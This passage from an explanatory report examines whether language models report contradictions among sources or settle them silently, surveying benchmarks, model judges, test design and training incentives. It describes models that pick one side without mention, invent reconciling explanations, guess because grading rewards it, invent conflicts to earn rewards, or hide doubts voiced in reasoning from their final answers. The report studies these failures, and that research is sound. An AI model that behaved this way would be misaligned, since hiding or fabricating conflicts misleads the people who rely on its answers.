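The best solution is to change the format. A program could accept the chosen value, the rejected value and a code for "conflicting evidence" as three separate fields. Later steps could then carry the code forward or send the case to a person, but the code is useful only if a program or person reads that field.

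If the format can't change, the choice between a number and null depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong port fee costs $100 to correct and a person can check the file for $20. (For simplicity, assume that the check always finds the right answer.)

- If the model's best answer is 79% likely to be right, giving it has an expected cost of about $21, so there is little difference between answering and sending the file for a check.
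- If the two reports are equally good, answering has an expected cost of $50, so the check is clearly better.
- If a wrong fee costs $10,000, the check is better even when the model is 99% sure, since answering has an expected cost of $100.

The model usually has no information about how much harm a wrong answer or a null would cause. Whoever builds the system can estimate both, so they should decide when the model returns null.

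### When the stakes are high

High stakes strengthen the case for reporting. Suppose an old hospital record lists a penicillin allergy and a newer one lists no allergies. The usual rule for outdated facts is to trust the newer record, but the allergy may be missing because nobody asked about it. Even if the chance of a real allergy is only 5%, the model should tell the doctor about the older entry, because a severe reaction can kill and asking the patient takes only a minute.

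Abstaining is not always the best response when the stakes are high. If an unconscious patient has a dangerous infection and the records conflict on whether they are allergic to penicillin, a model that only reports the conflict does not help the doctor choose a treatment. It should also suggest a suitable antibiotic that is safe whether or not the patient has the allergy, so that the doctor can act without first resolving the contradiction.

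Keeping warnings rare also matters more in this setting. A doctor who has dismissed twenty trivial discrepancies in a patient's file may also dismiss one about an allergy. A model should start with any disagreement that could change the treatment, and leave out differences in how two nurses rounded the patient's weight.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to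 understand and choose for themselves.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how far a model should act on its own view of what someone wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked. But a guess about what the user would choose after more thought does not count as the user's choice. This concerns people's wishes, not disputed facts, but in both cases the worry is similar: a model may privately make a choice for someone.

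An earlier version, from October 2025, was more explicit about mistakes. It listed several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which the company uses in training. It asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, but to disagree with experts when it has good reason.

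They distinguish a weak duty to volunteer information from a stronger duty not to deceive. Other considerations can outweigh the weak duty, for example if the information isn't helpful enough to include. The stronger duty rules out creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis".

Settling a contradiction without reporting it could fall under either the duty to share useful information or the duty not to deceive. A model that leaves out an old and plainly superseded figure only withholds something of little use. If it answers "Monday, according to the port" while holding an equally good report of Wednesday, its answer is technically true but gives a false impression of the evidence.

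Askell and colleagues also allow Claude to explore ideas freely in its reasoning, but they do not want its final response to contradict or break from a completed line of reasoning. This is relevant when a model identifies a conflict while reasoning but omits it from its final response.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also warns against too much caution. It lists unnecessary caveats and "wishy-washy" responses among the faults to avoid, and calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It gives no detailed procedure for handling sources of unequal quality, but mentions how to weigh search results of differing reliability as an example of a topic Anthropic might cover in separate guidelines.

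Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

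## How can a test measure whether a model reports contradictions?

If a model picks the right side of a contradiction without mentioning the conflict, a test of accuracy can't detect the omission. Tests that check whether an answer's sources support it, instead of comparing it with a known truth, can miss the omission too.

FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that the sources support. It treats the sources as one pool, so a claim needs only one supporting document. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer can therefore look supported even if half of the documents contradict it. Suppose a file holds four reports about a ship. The port and the harbour pilot say it docked on Monday, and the shipping agent and a customs officer say Wednesday. The answers "Monday" and "Wednesday" would each get the maximum score of 1.0.

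Fact-checking datasets often label a claim as supported once one passage confirms it, without checking whether other passages contradict it. Semnani and colleagues give the example of a claim that a French nobleman received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. One part of Wikipedia confirms this, but a table elsewhere dates the title 23 years earlier. They found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

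### ConflictScore step by step

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to keep the documents separate. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. A model compares each claim with each document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

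If S is the number of documents that support a claim and C is the number that contradict it, the scores are:

CS-C = (number of claims with both S > 0 and C > 0) / (number of claims)

CS-R = the average of C / (S + C) over all claims

CS-C measures how many of the claims are disputed, and CS-R measures how much of the relevant evidence is against them. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose the model's full answer is "The ship docked on Monday with a cargo of coffee." The port and the agent both mention coffee, and nobody mentions any other cargo.

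| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Disputed? | C / (S + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ship docked on Monday | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| It carried coffee | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |

One of the two claims is disputed, so CS-C is 0.5. CS-R is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. A better answer would be "The ship docked on Monday according to the port and the pilot, or on Wednesday according to the agent and customs." If the first step keeps this as one claim, all four documents support part of it and both scores are 0.

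In a real example from the paper, a model answered that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than its predecessor. One document supported this answer and five contradicted it, so CS-C was 1 and CS-R was 5/6, or about 0.83.

The scores can miss that an answer reported a conflict. If the first step splits the better answer into "the port says Monday" and "the agent says Wednesday", each half may count as disputed. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened when they asked models to write short reports from conflicting web pages. Detailed instructions to attribute claims and acknowledge disagreement barely changed the scores, and raised CS-C for Qwen3-32B from 0.54 to 0.56.

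Some bad answers also get good scores. "The ship docked on Friday" gets a perfect CS-C of 0 because no document supports it, so the claim doesn't count as disputed. Its CS-R is 1, which is a good reason to publish both scores. "The ship docked that week" gets 0 on both, although it hides the disagreement. Every document also counts equally, so an answer that rightly ignores a conspiracy site is marked down as much as one that ignores a reference work. A low ConflictScore is therefore weak evidence that a model reported a contradiction, unless someone also reads a sample of the answers.

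### How accurate are the labels?

To test the labelling step, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items pairs a claim with a set of documents, and the task is to decide whether some documents support the claim while others contradict it. The documents conflict in this way in 1,280 of the items.

| Model | Conflicts caught | Clean items wrongly flagged | Clean items wrongly flagged, real web pages only |
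|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.1% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.6% | 5.0% | 29.1% |

The last column covers ConflictingQA, the part of ConflictBench that uses real web pages about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. It has only 79 clean items, so the figures are rough, but they are far higher than the overall rates. This is probably because the clean items in the other four datasets are easy. Each has one document that supports the claim and two random documents from other questions, which a model is unlikely to mistake for contradictions. The overall rates of 2% to 5% are therefore probably lower than they would be for search results, where all the documents tend to be about the same subject.

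Another 291 of the conflicts come from AmbigDocs, which collects documents about different people or places with the same name. In one item, the claim is about a Thomas Douglas who acquired land for a settlement, and the document is about General Thomas Monteath Douglas of the Bengal Army. The model labelled the document irrelevant, and the benchmark counted this as an error because its label was "contradict". But the claim and the document can both be true, so the model was arguably right.

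The evidence on agreement with human raters is thin. The researchers read 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 measured errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 28. Of the rest, 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, six were mistakes of inference and five were mix-ups between people or things. If the sample is typical, Gemini's true error rate is less than half the measured 6.5%. However, the researchers checked only cases where the model and the label disagreed, so they would have missed cases where both were wrong in the same way. Such cases could easily occur in ConflictingQA, whose labels came from two older language models that agreed with each other. The researchers also did not compare CS-C or CS-R with human ratings of whole answers.

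### Does feedback about conflicts improve answers?

Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to correct answers. They used a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model answered each question from ten Google results. If its answer was disputed, the model received the conflicting evidence and answered again. For comparison, they tried a prompt that told models to watch for contradictions and choose the most reliable answer.

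| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about contradictions | Second answer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Feedback outperformed the prompt by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Across the four models, it corrected about 98 of the 173 disputed answers that had been wrong but introduced errors in about 23 of the 744 that had been right. One of these errors was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said otherwise.

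Part of the gain might come from the second attempt, which models got only in the feedback condition. Some would probably have corrected a few answers if the researchers had asked them to think again without mentioning the conflicts. The models could also answer only A or B, so the result shows their accuracy but not whether they would report a contradiction.

About 81% of the disputed answers were right to begin with, so conflicting evidence is a reason to check an answer but doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

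### Natural contradictions and planted ones

The datasets in ConflictBench mix planted contradictions with natural ones. Planting contradictions is easy and lets researchers change one fact while leaving everything else alone, but the results can be strange. In one dataset, a program that swaps names produced the sentence "Brownsea Island lies in Christine Ohuruogu opposite the town of Poole". Ohuruogu is a British sprinter, so a human reader would take this for a misprint rather than conflicting evidence about where the island is.

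Natural contradictions are more realistic but take a lot of work to collect. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from the warning tags that Wikipedia's editors put on inconsistent articles. They checked 261 tags and confirmed only 130 as valid, and annotating a tag took about half an hour. This produced 253 cases, each with a question and two short passages that support different answers. In 36% of the cases, the contradiction appears only after some reasoning. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 deaths, which implies a different number.

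*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the cost of finding conflicting evidence by using fact-checking datasets on climate and health, which already contain claims that some evidence supports and other evidence refutes. Annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted, wrote questions about it and marked which answers were incompatible. This produced 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without, usually with about six passages each. A reviewer checked 40 of the questions and agreed with 92% of the conflicts.

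The largest of these natural collections is ConfRAG, which Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*. It has 1,814 questions, such as whether to avoid dairy products when you have a cold, with an average of 9.58 web pages per question and about 2,000 words per page. GPT-4o extracted an answer from each page and grouped the pages that agreed. Two people then checked each question, and a third settled their disagreements. They found contradictory answers for 57.2% of the questions. The researchers left out pages that seemed to support several conflicting answers, which makes grading easier but makes the test less like a real search.

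Naturally occurring contradictions also become outdated. According to Semnani and colleagues, Wikipedia's editors have since resolved many of the contradictions used to build WikiContradict. The stored passages still disagree, but a newer model may have learned the corrected version, which would give it a reason to prefer one side.

A natural "clean" case is never quite certain either. Semnani and colleagues collected 955 Wikipedia facts and had annotators read an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent, but a contradiction could still exist elsewhere. The best automatic system scored an AUC of 0.751 on this collection, where guessing would score 0.5. The task is harder than ConflictBench because the system has to search all of Wikipedia and because the researchers chose facts that looked as if they might be inconsistent.

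Researchers can vary planted contradictions one feature at a time, so these are better for finding out what makes a model fail to report a contradiction. Natural contradictions are better for estimating how often a model in use will miss a contradiction or report one that doesn't exist.

### What counts as a good answer?

Hou and colleagues graded answers as follows:

- **Correct:** the answer gives both sides, shows that they conflict and doesn't favour either.
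- **Partially correct:** it gives only one side, or gives both and favours one.
- **Incorrect:** it gives neither, or combines them as if both could be true.

One question is how many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a liqueur. The answer "Either three or two" is correct if the model also explains that the passages contradict each other, and "Two" is partially correct.

People graded five models' answers on 48 of the cases. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave correct answers 2% to 10% of the time and partially correct ones 81% to 94% of the time. When prompted to consider conflicting information, the best model, Llama 3 70B, gave correct answers 44% of the time, up from 10%. Most of the gain came from explicit contradictions, where its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 60%. On contradictions that require reasoning, its share rose from 6% to 18%. All five models are now very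 old.

The middle grade is too broad to measure silent resolution. It covers both a model that answers "two" and one that answers "probably two, although the other passage gives three". The rule against favouring a side makes sense for WikiContradict, where both passages come from Wikipedia and the researchers treat them as equally trustworthy, but it would penalise the best answers in a test where the conflicts can be resolved.

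Nachshoni and colleagues grade each pair of answers separately. *Recall* is the share of conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting. *Precision* is the share of pairs it presents as conflicting that really conflict. Suppose the sources support three answers, and only two of them conflict with each other. A response that describes all three as disputed flags three pairs, only one of which conflicts, so its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/3. A vague remark that "sources disagree" therefore can't earn full marks.

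Eight models tested in May 2025 with an ordinary prompt had recall between 38% (GPT-4o) and 68% (OpenAI's o3) and precision between 80% and 86%. Telling them to point out conflicts raised recall by 7.5 to 28 percentage points. The hardest questions mixed compatible and incompatible answers, and average recall on them was 46% with the ordinary prompt and only 53% with the instruction.

An annotator also read 160 responses and found errors in 80 of them. The errors show that silent resolution is only one way to hide a conflict:

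- **Choosing one answer (42%).** Asked about the ice in Antarctica, a model replied that it gains 82 billion tonnes a year, and left out a source that had it losing 220 billion.
- **Blurring the answers together (17%).** Two estimates of global warming, 0.45°C and 0.8°C, became a rise of "between 0.45 to 0.8".
- **Inventing an explanation (13%).** A model claimed that the rise was 0.45°C until 1945 and 0.8°C after that.
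- **Not answering (5%).** Asked how fast Greenland is losing ice, a model replied that Greenland is a large landmass covered in ice.

The invented explanation is arguably the worst of these because it mentions both figures and so looks like a careful answer. It would pass a test that only checked whether both figures appeared.

For ConfRAG, Yuan and colleagues gave models five of the pages for a question and asked them to group the pages that agreed with each other, then state each group's answer and reasons. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

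| | Grouping | Answers | Reasons | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 85% |
| People | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 100% |

The prompt included the correct number of groups, because otherwise a model could put every page in its own group. But asking a model to find two different answers also tells it that the pages differ. The test therefore measures how well models organise a disagreement, not whether they would mention it unprompted. This may also help explain why models scored higher on contradictory questions than on the others. GPT-4.1's grouping score was 0.51 on contradictory questions and 0.40 on the others.

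The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks. A grouping scores 0 if it puts a page in two groups or leaves one out, as about a quarter of GPT-4.1's responses did. If the average includes those zeros, its valid groupings scored about 0.61, not far below the human 0.69. The answers are also graded by keywords, which can miss a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer, for example because the keyword "No" also appears in "Not always". Even people matched only about half of the expected answers, so the grading probably causes much of the shortfall.

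### Errors of model judges

Most tests use a model judge because keyword matching is crude and human graders are expensive. Judges seem to have particular trouble with contradictions. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a study of answers based on several sources, compared a judge with human graders on four kinds of judgement and found the lowest agreement on contradiction. One reason is that a sentence such as "it docked on Monday if the port is right" can be read as a claim about Monday or as a warning. The effect on the overall score was small. Models resolved conflicts in 52.5% of cases according to the judge, and in 51.2% after correction against human grades.

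An automated judge can have a small average error and still make a large error about one model. Hou and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as a judge, and for four of the five models it marked the same or nearly the same share of answers correct as human graders did. But it marked 39.6% of Mistral 7B's answers correct, compared with 20.8% for the human graders. Mistral often gave both answers and then explained the conflict away, which the judge wrongly counted as reporting the conflict. When the same judge graded all 253 cases, Mistral came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama 3 70B with 45.8%. On the sample that people graded, the human graders gave Llama 3 70B a score more than twice as high as Mistral's.

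Nachshoni and colleagues compared their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, with a person on 120 responses. The correlations were between 0.62 and 0.67, which they call strong, but the judge and the person could still disagree on many individual responses. The person put o3's recall with the ordinary prompt at 47%, while the judge put it at 68% on the whole test. The small sample may explain part of the difference.

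Researchers can limit these errors by having people grade some answers from every model, not just a pooled sample, and by asking the judge narrower questions. For example, "Does the response give Wednesday as a possible day?" is easier to answer reliably than "Does the response handle the conflict well?"

### Four versions of every case

A test needs some cases without contradictions. Otherwise, a model that always replied "the sources disagree" would get full marks, even with perfect grading. Hou and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they rewrote their passages to remove the contradictions. GPT-4 had detected about 88% of the original contradictions, but it confirmed only 44% of the repaired cases as free of conflict. In the others, it made up reasons why the passages disagreed.

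A better test would include four versions of each case that differ as little as possible. In this example, every version includes a port report, an agent's report and a dated photograph of the ship at its berth. The reader needs the docking day to calculate a fee that changes daily.

| Version | Port | Agent | Photograph | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Monday | Monday | Thursday | "Monday", with no warning |
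| Gap | No day given | No day given | Thursday | The file doesn't show which day the ship docked |
| Resolvable conflict | Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday | "Monday", with a note that the agent's report of Wednesday can't be right |
| Unresolvable conflict | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Both days and who reported them, without choosing one |

If one source says a ship docked on Tuesday and another says Wednesday, a photograph of the ship in port on Tuesday settles the conflict, because a ship that docked on Wednesday could not have been there yet. A photograph from Thursday would not settle it, since the ship would be in port under either account.

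A model that gives the same kind of response every time passes only one version:

| Response to every version | Clean | Gap | Resolvable | Unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "I can't determine the day" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Monday, although the agent gives Wednesday" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "The port gives Monday and the agent gives Wednesday, so the day is uncertain" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

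Each of the four habits scores 25%, but all of them score zero if a model must pass every version of a case to get credit for it.

One simple score is the percentage of conflicting cases in which the model reports a conflict minus the percentage of clean cases in which it reports one. A model that always reports a conflict scores 0 (100 − 100), as does a model that never reports one. GPT-4 scores about 32 (88 − 56) on WikiContradict, and the checkers in the tax study score 74.5 (77 − 2.5).

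The test should also record separately whether the answer is right, whether the model reports the conflict and whether it abstains. The answer "Monday, although the agent gives Wednesday" reports the conflict but still fails the unresolvable version, because it chooses a day without good reason. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *From Evidence to Judgment*, with separate scores for whether a model answers only when it should, whether it responds appropriately to the type of conflict, whether its sources support its claims, and whether it adopts the correct answer as its own conclusion. They point out that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that answers with false confidence.

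Their test of 736 questions includes most of the same cases as the four versions. It covers sources that agree, outdated facts, misinformation and conflicting opinions, along with 128 questions that can't be answered from the documents. But each category has different questions, so a low score on conflicting opinions could mean that those questions were harder. In a matched test, the question and most of the file stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the change in the evidence.

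Existing studies use parts of the matched design. Sadowski and Chudziak used clean, incomplete and contradictory versions of their tax cases, but they removed one type of fact and contradicted another. Yang and colleagues paired conflicting cases with consistent ones that had the same question and surrounding text. For several types of conflict, they made the consistent version by deleting the evidence on one side, which also made it shorter. A model could learn to associate longer files with conflict, so changing a document is safer than deleting it.

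Planted changes need checking too. Sadowski and Chudziak removed eight of their contradictions after a review found that they weren't genuine. In one type, the added sentence described a widow as "not married", which is consistent with her being a widow. The researchers should also swap the days between the sources and vary the order of the documents, so that a model can't do well by always trusting the port or the first report.

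### Why most warnings can be wrong

Contradictions are much more common in a matched test than in ordinary files. This makes the test efficient, but it also makes a checker's warnings look more trustworthy than they will be in use. The share of warnings that are right depends on the share of files with a contradiction (b), the share of contradictions the checker catches (d) and the share of clean files it flags (f).

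share of warnings that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table uses the average rates from the tax study, 77% for d and 2.5% for f, and assumes 10,000 files, each either contradictory or clean.

| Files with a contradiction | Contradictions caught | Clean files wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the tax study | 4,158 | 115 | 97% |
| 25% | 1,925 | 188 | 91% |
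| 5% | 385 | 238 | 62% |
| 1% | 77 | 248 | 24% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but at 1% about three out of four of its warnings are wrong.

Semnani and colleagues' search of Wikipedia had a similar result, with only 23 of the system's 44 warnings (52%) correct. On ConflictBench's real web pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 94% of conflicts but also flagged 16.5% of clean items. At those rates, only 23% of warnings would be correct if 5% of files had a contradiction.

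A checker whose warnings are mostly wrong can still be useful. In the 1% row, about one in four flagged files contains a real contradiction, compared with one in a hundred files picked at random. If checking a file takes a minute and a missed contradiction could harm a patient, the false flags are worth tolerating. They are a bigger problem if the warnings go to a busy reader who can't check them.

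If 1% of files contain a contradiction, a checker must wrongly flag fewer than one clean file in 1,000 for 90% of its warnings to be right. When a checker flags none of the n clean files in a test, its true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That limit is about 3% for the tax study's 91 clean cases and 0.3% for ConflictBench's 1,013 clean items. To show that a checker meets the requirement, a test would need about 3,500 clean files with no false flags.

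## Can prompts, checks and training make models report contradictions?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading rewards guessing. Because only a guess has a chance of earning the point, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn the point when the search fails to settle the question.

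In a review of ten popular tests, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model judge that can give partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper lists 2.) If a model's confidence is exactly t, its expected score from answering is t − (1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 0, the same as from abstaining, so answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above t. The researchers want the main tests to adopt this rule because they expect poor scores on those tests to outweigh good scores on a few separate tests of honesty.

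The argument is theoretical. It proves which responses score best, but not how strongly test scores shape the models that companies release.

It also applies less directly to contradictions than to gaps. If the grader only looks for "Monday", a model that answers "Monday, although the shipping agent gives Wednesday" still gets the point, so reporting the contradiction neither lowers nor raises its score.

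Stricter grading penalises a model for reporting a contradiction. *SEEDS* (2026) describes a search agent whose main training reward is 1 if its final answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. If the agent added a conflicting date to that answer, it would score 0. A smaller bonus depends on which documents the agent opens. For questions from one dataset, the bonus rewards opening pages that annotators listed as supporting the answer and treats other pages that contain the answer as neutral. A page that contradicts the expected answer would usually be in neither group, so the agent could lose points for opening it.

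### Designing a reward for reporting

Suppose a model must either pick a side or report the contradiction. It gains 1 point if the grader marks its pick correct, loses c points if the grader marks it wrong, and gains r points for reporting. If q is the chance that the grader marks the pick correct, picking a side scores q − (1 − q)c on average, and reporting scores higher only when r is greater than that.

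| Chance that the pick is marked correct (q) | No penalty (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each cell gives the value that r, the reward for reporting the contradiction, has to exceed. Without a penalty for wrong picks, a model facing two equally good accounts should pick one unless reporting the contradiction earns more than half a point. With a penalty of 1, any positive reward for reporting it is enough.

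Whether a model scores better by picking an answer than by reporting a contradiction depends on how likely the answer is to match the answer key, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. If researchers planted a contradiction in an ordinary document and kept the original answer as the key, a model that learns to recognise the original text can be almost certain of picking the answer that scores. It then gains little by reporting the contradiction, even if the evidence looks balanced to a reader.

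A reward for reporting can also encourage a model to invent contradictions. Suppose c is 1 and r is 0.3, and the model is 60% sure of its answer to a question whose documents all agree. Answering earns 0.2 on average, while reporting a contradiction earns 0.3 if the grader doesn't check whether it exists. False reports therefore need their own penalty.

A better design would score the report separately from the answer, so that the model doesn't have to give up one for the other. Whatever its answer, the model could earn a bonus b for reporting a real contradiction and lose f for a false flag. If the model thinks the contradiction has a probability p of being real, reporting it raises the model's expected score when p is above f/(b + f). This threshold is 50% when b and f are equal, and 75% when f is three times b. The penalty for picking the wrong side would still discourage the model from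 choosing one when the evidence is balanced.

### Prompts and checks before answering

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. The simplest change is to mention that there may be contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested this with 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lie on an imaginary map, asking models either to work out how two of the objects were related or to point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 38% and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in 58%. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o4-mini, did so in 91% and 99% of cases.

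Some models report a contradiction almost every time when the prompt allows for one and they reason before answering. But every set in this test was contradictory, so the test didn't measure how often models report a contradiction where there is none.

Naming the type of conflict first, checking for contradictions in a separate call, and giving feedback on disputed claims also helped in the studies described earlier.

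A more elaborate approach gives each document its own copy of the model. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, call their version MADAM-RAG. It works like this:

1. Each copy reads the question and one document, and answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
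3. The first copies read this summary and either defend or revise their answers.
4. The process stops when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The first step stops a claim in four documents from outweighing a claim in only one. In the paper's example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third gives a false date of 1998. The aggregator should keep the first two dates and drop the third.

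Wang and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes these problems. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question has one to three correct answers, with one to three documents supporting each answer. The researchers added up to two documents in which they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. On average, a question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer.

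A response passes only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one. The table compares the debate with a single prompt that contains all the documents. FaithEval tests whether models resist false information, while AmbigDocs contains documents about different entities that share a name, none of them false.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
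|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped in every case, but only by 2 to 6 percentage points on RAMDocs. With five documents and three rounds, it can also take 18 calls to the model instead of one.

A more basic problem is that the grading can penalize a system for reporting a contradiction. The answer "1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, although one document gives 1998 for the player" would fail because it contains a wrong date. Wang and colleagues want the system to discard false information, and it can get full marks without mentioning that it did so. The two dates it should keep don't contradict each other, since they belong to different people.

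The test can also require more than the documents support. In one experiment, each of two correct answers had one supporting document, and the researchers added up to three documents that supported the same wrong answer. As the number of false documents increased, accuracy fell 46% for the methods without debate, and it fell for the debate method too. But a reader with only those documents would have good reason to take the wrong answer seriously, unless something in them indicated that it was wrong.

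Newer systems come closer to reporting contradictions. *ConflictRAG* (2026) looks for conflicts among the documents before it answers. If it finds one, it answers from the most credible source and adds notes on the conflict, the sources and its confidence level. If it finds none, it answers as usual, so readers get no warning about any conflict it missed.

The paper also proposes a score for such systems, weighted 35% for answer accuracy, 25% for detecting conflicts, 25% for resolving them appropriately and 15% for faithfulness to the sources. The paper acknowledges that the score favours systems with a separate conflict step, so it is a poor way to compare them with systems that have none.

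*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also puts detection in a separate step, but leaves the decision to a person. It argues that the step should be separate because a model can't be relied on to detect a disagreement while writing an answer. The tax cases support this, since the same models found most contradictions when checking but missed most when calculating. Leaving every conflict to a person is safer than settling it silently, but that person then has to handle all the outdated figures and obvious errors that a model could have resolved.

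### Has training made the problem worse?

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers adjust it with further examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, which such training concentrates on. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models think for longer, it answered ordinary questions more accurately, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

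The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, which internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except when the question lacked needed details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention. The reduction is what one would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, but the experiment covered only one family of models, and the last stage could have reduced abstention for other reasons.

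The problem persists in some newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they tended to do worse when they should abstain, even though they wrote at least as much reasoning as they did for questions with answers. The paper attributes this to reasoning training, based on a comparison with the models' non-reasoning versions. Rewarding models for reasoning efficiently improved abstention.

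None of this shows that reasoning makes models worse at reporting contradictions. AbstentionBench's six groups of questions include false premises, outdated knowledge and missing details, but not conflicting evidence. In the test with the imaginary map, reasoning models were much better at pointing out contradictions. Reasoning could well make a model more likely both to fill a gap with an assumption and to notice that two statements clash.

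Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever sets up the model) could make models abstain more often without many more wrong abstentions. They doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Can models learn to abstain?

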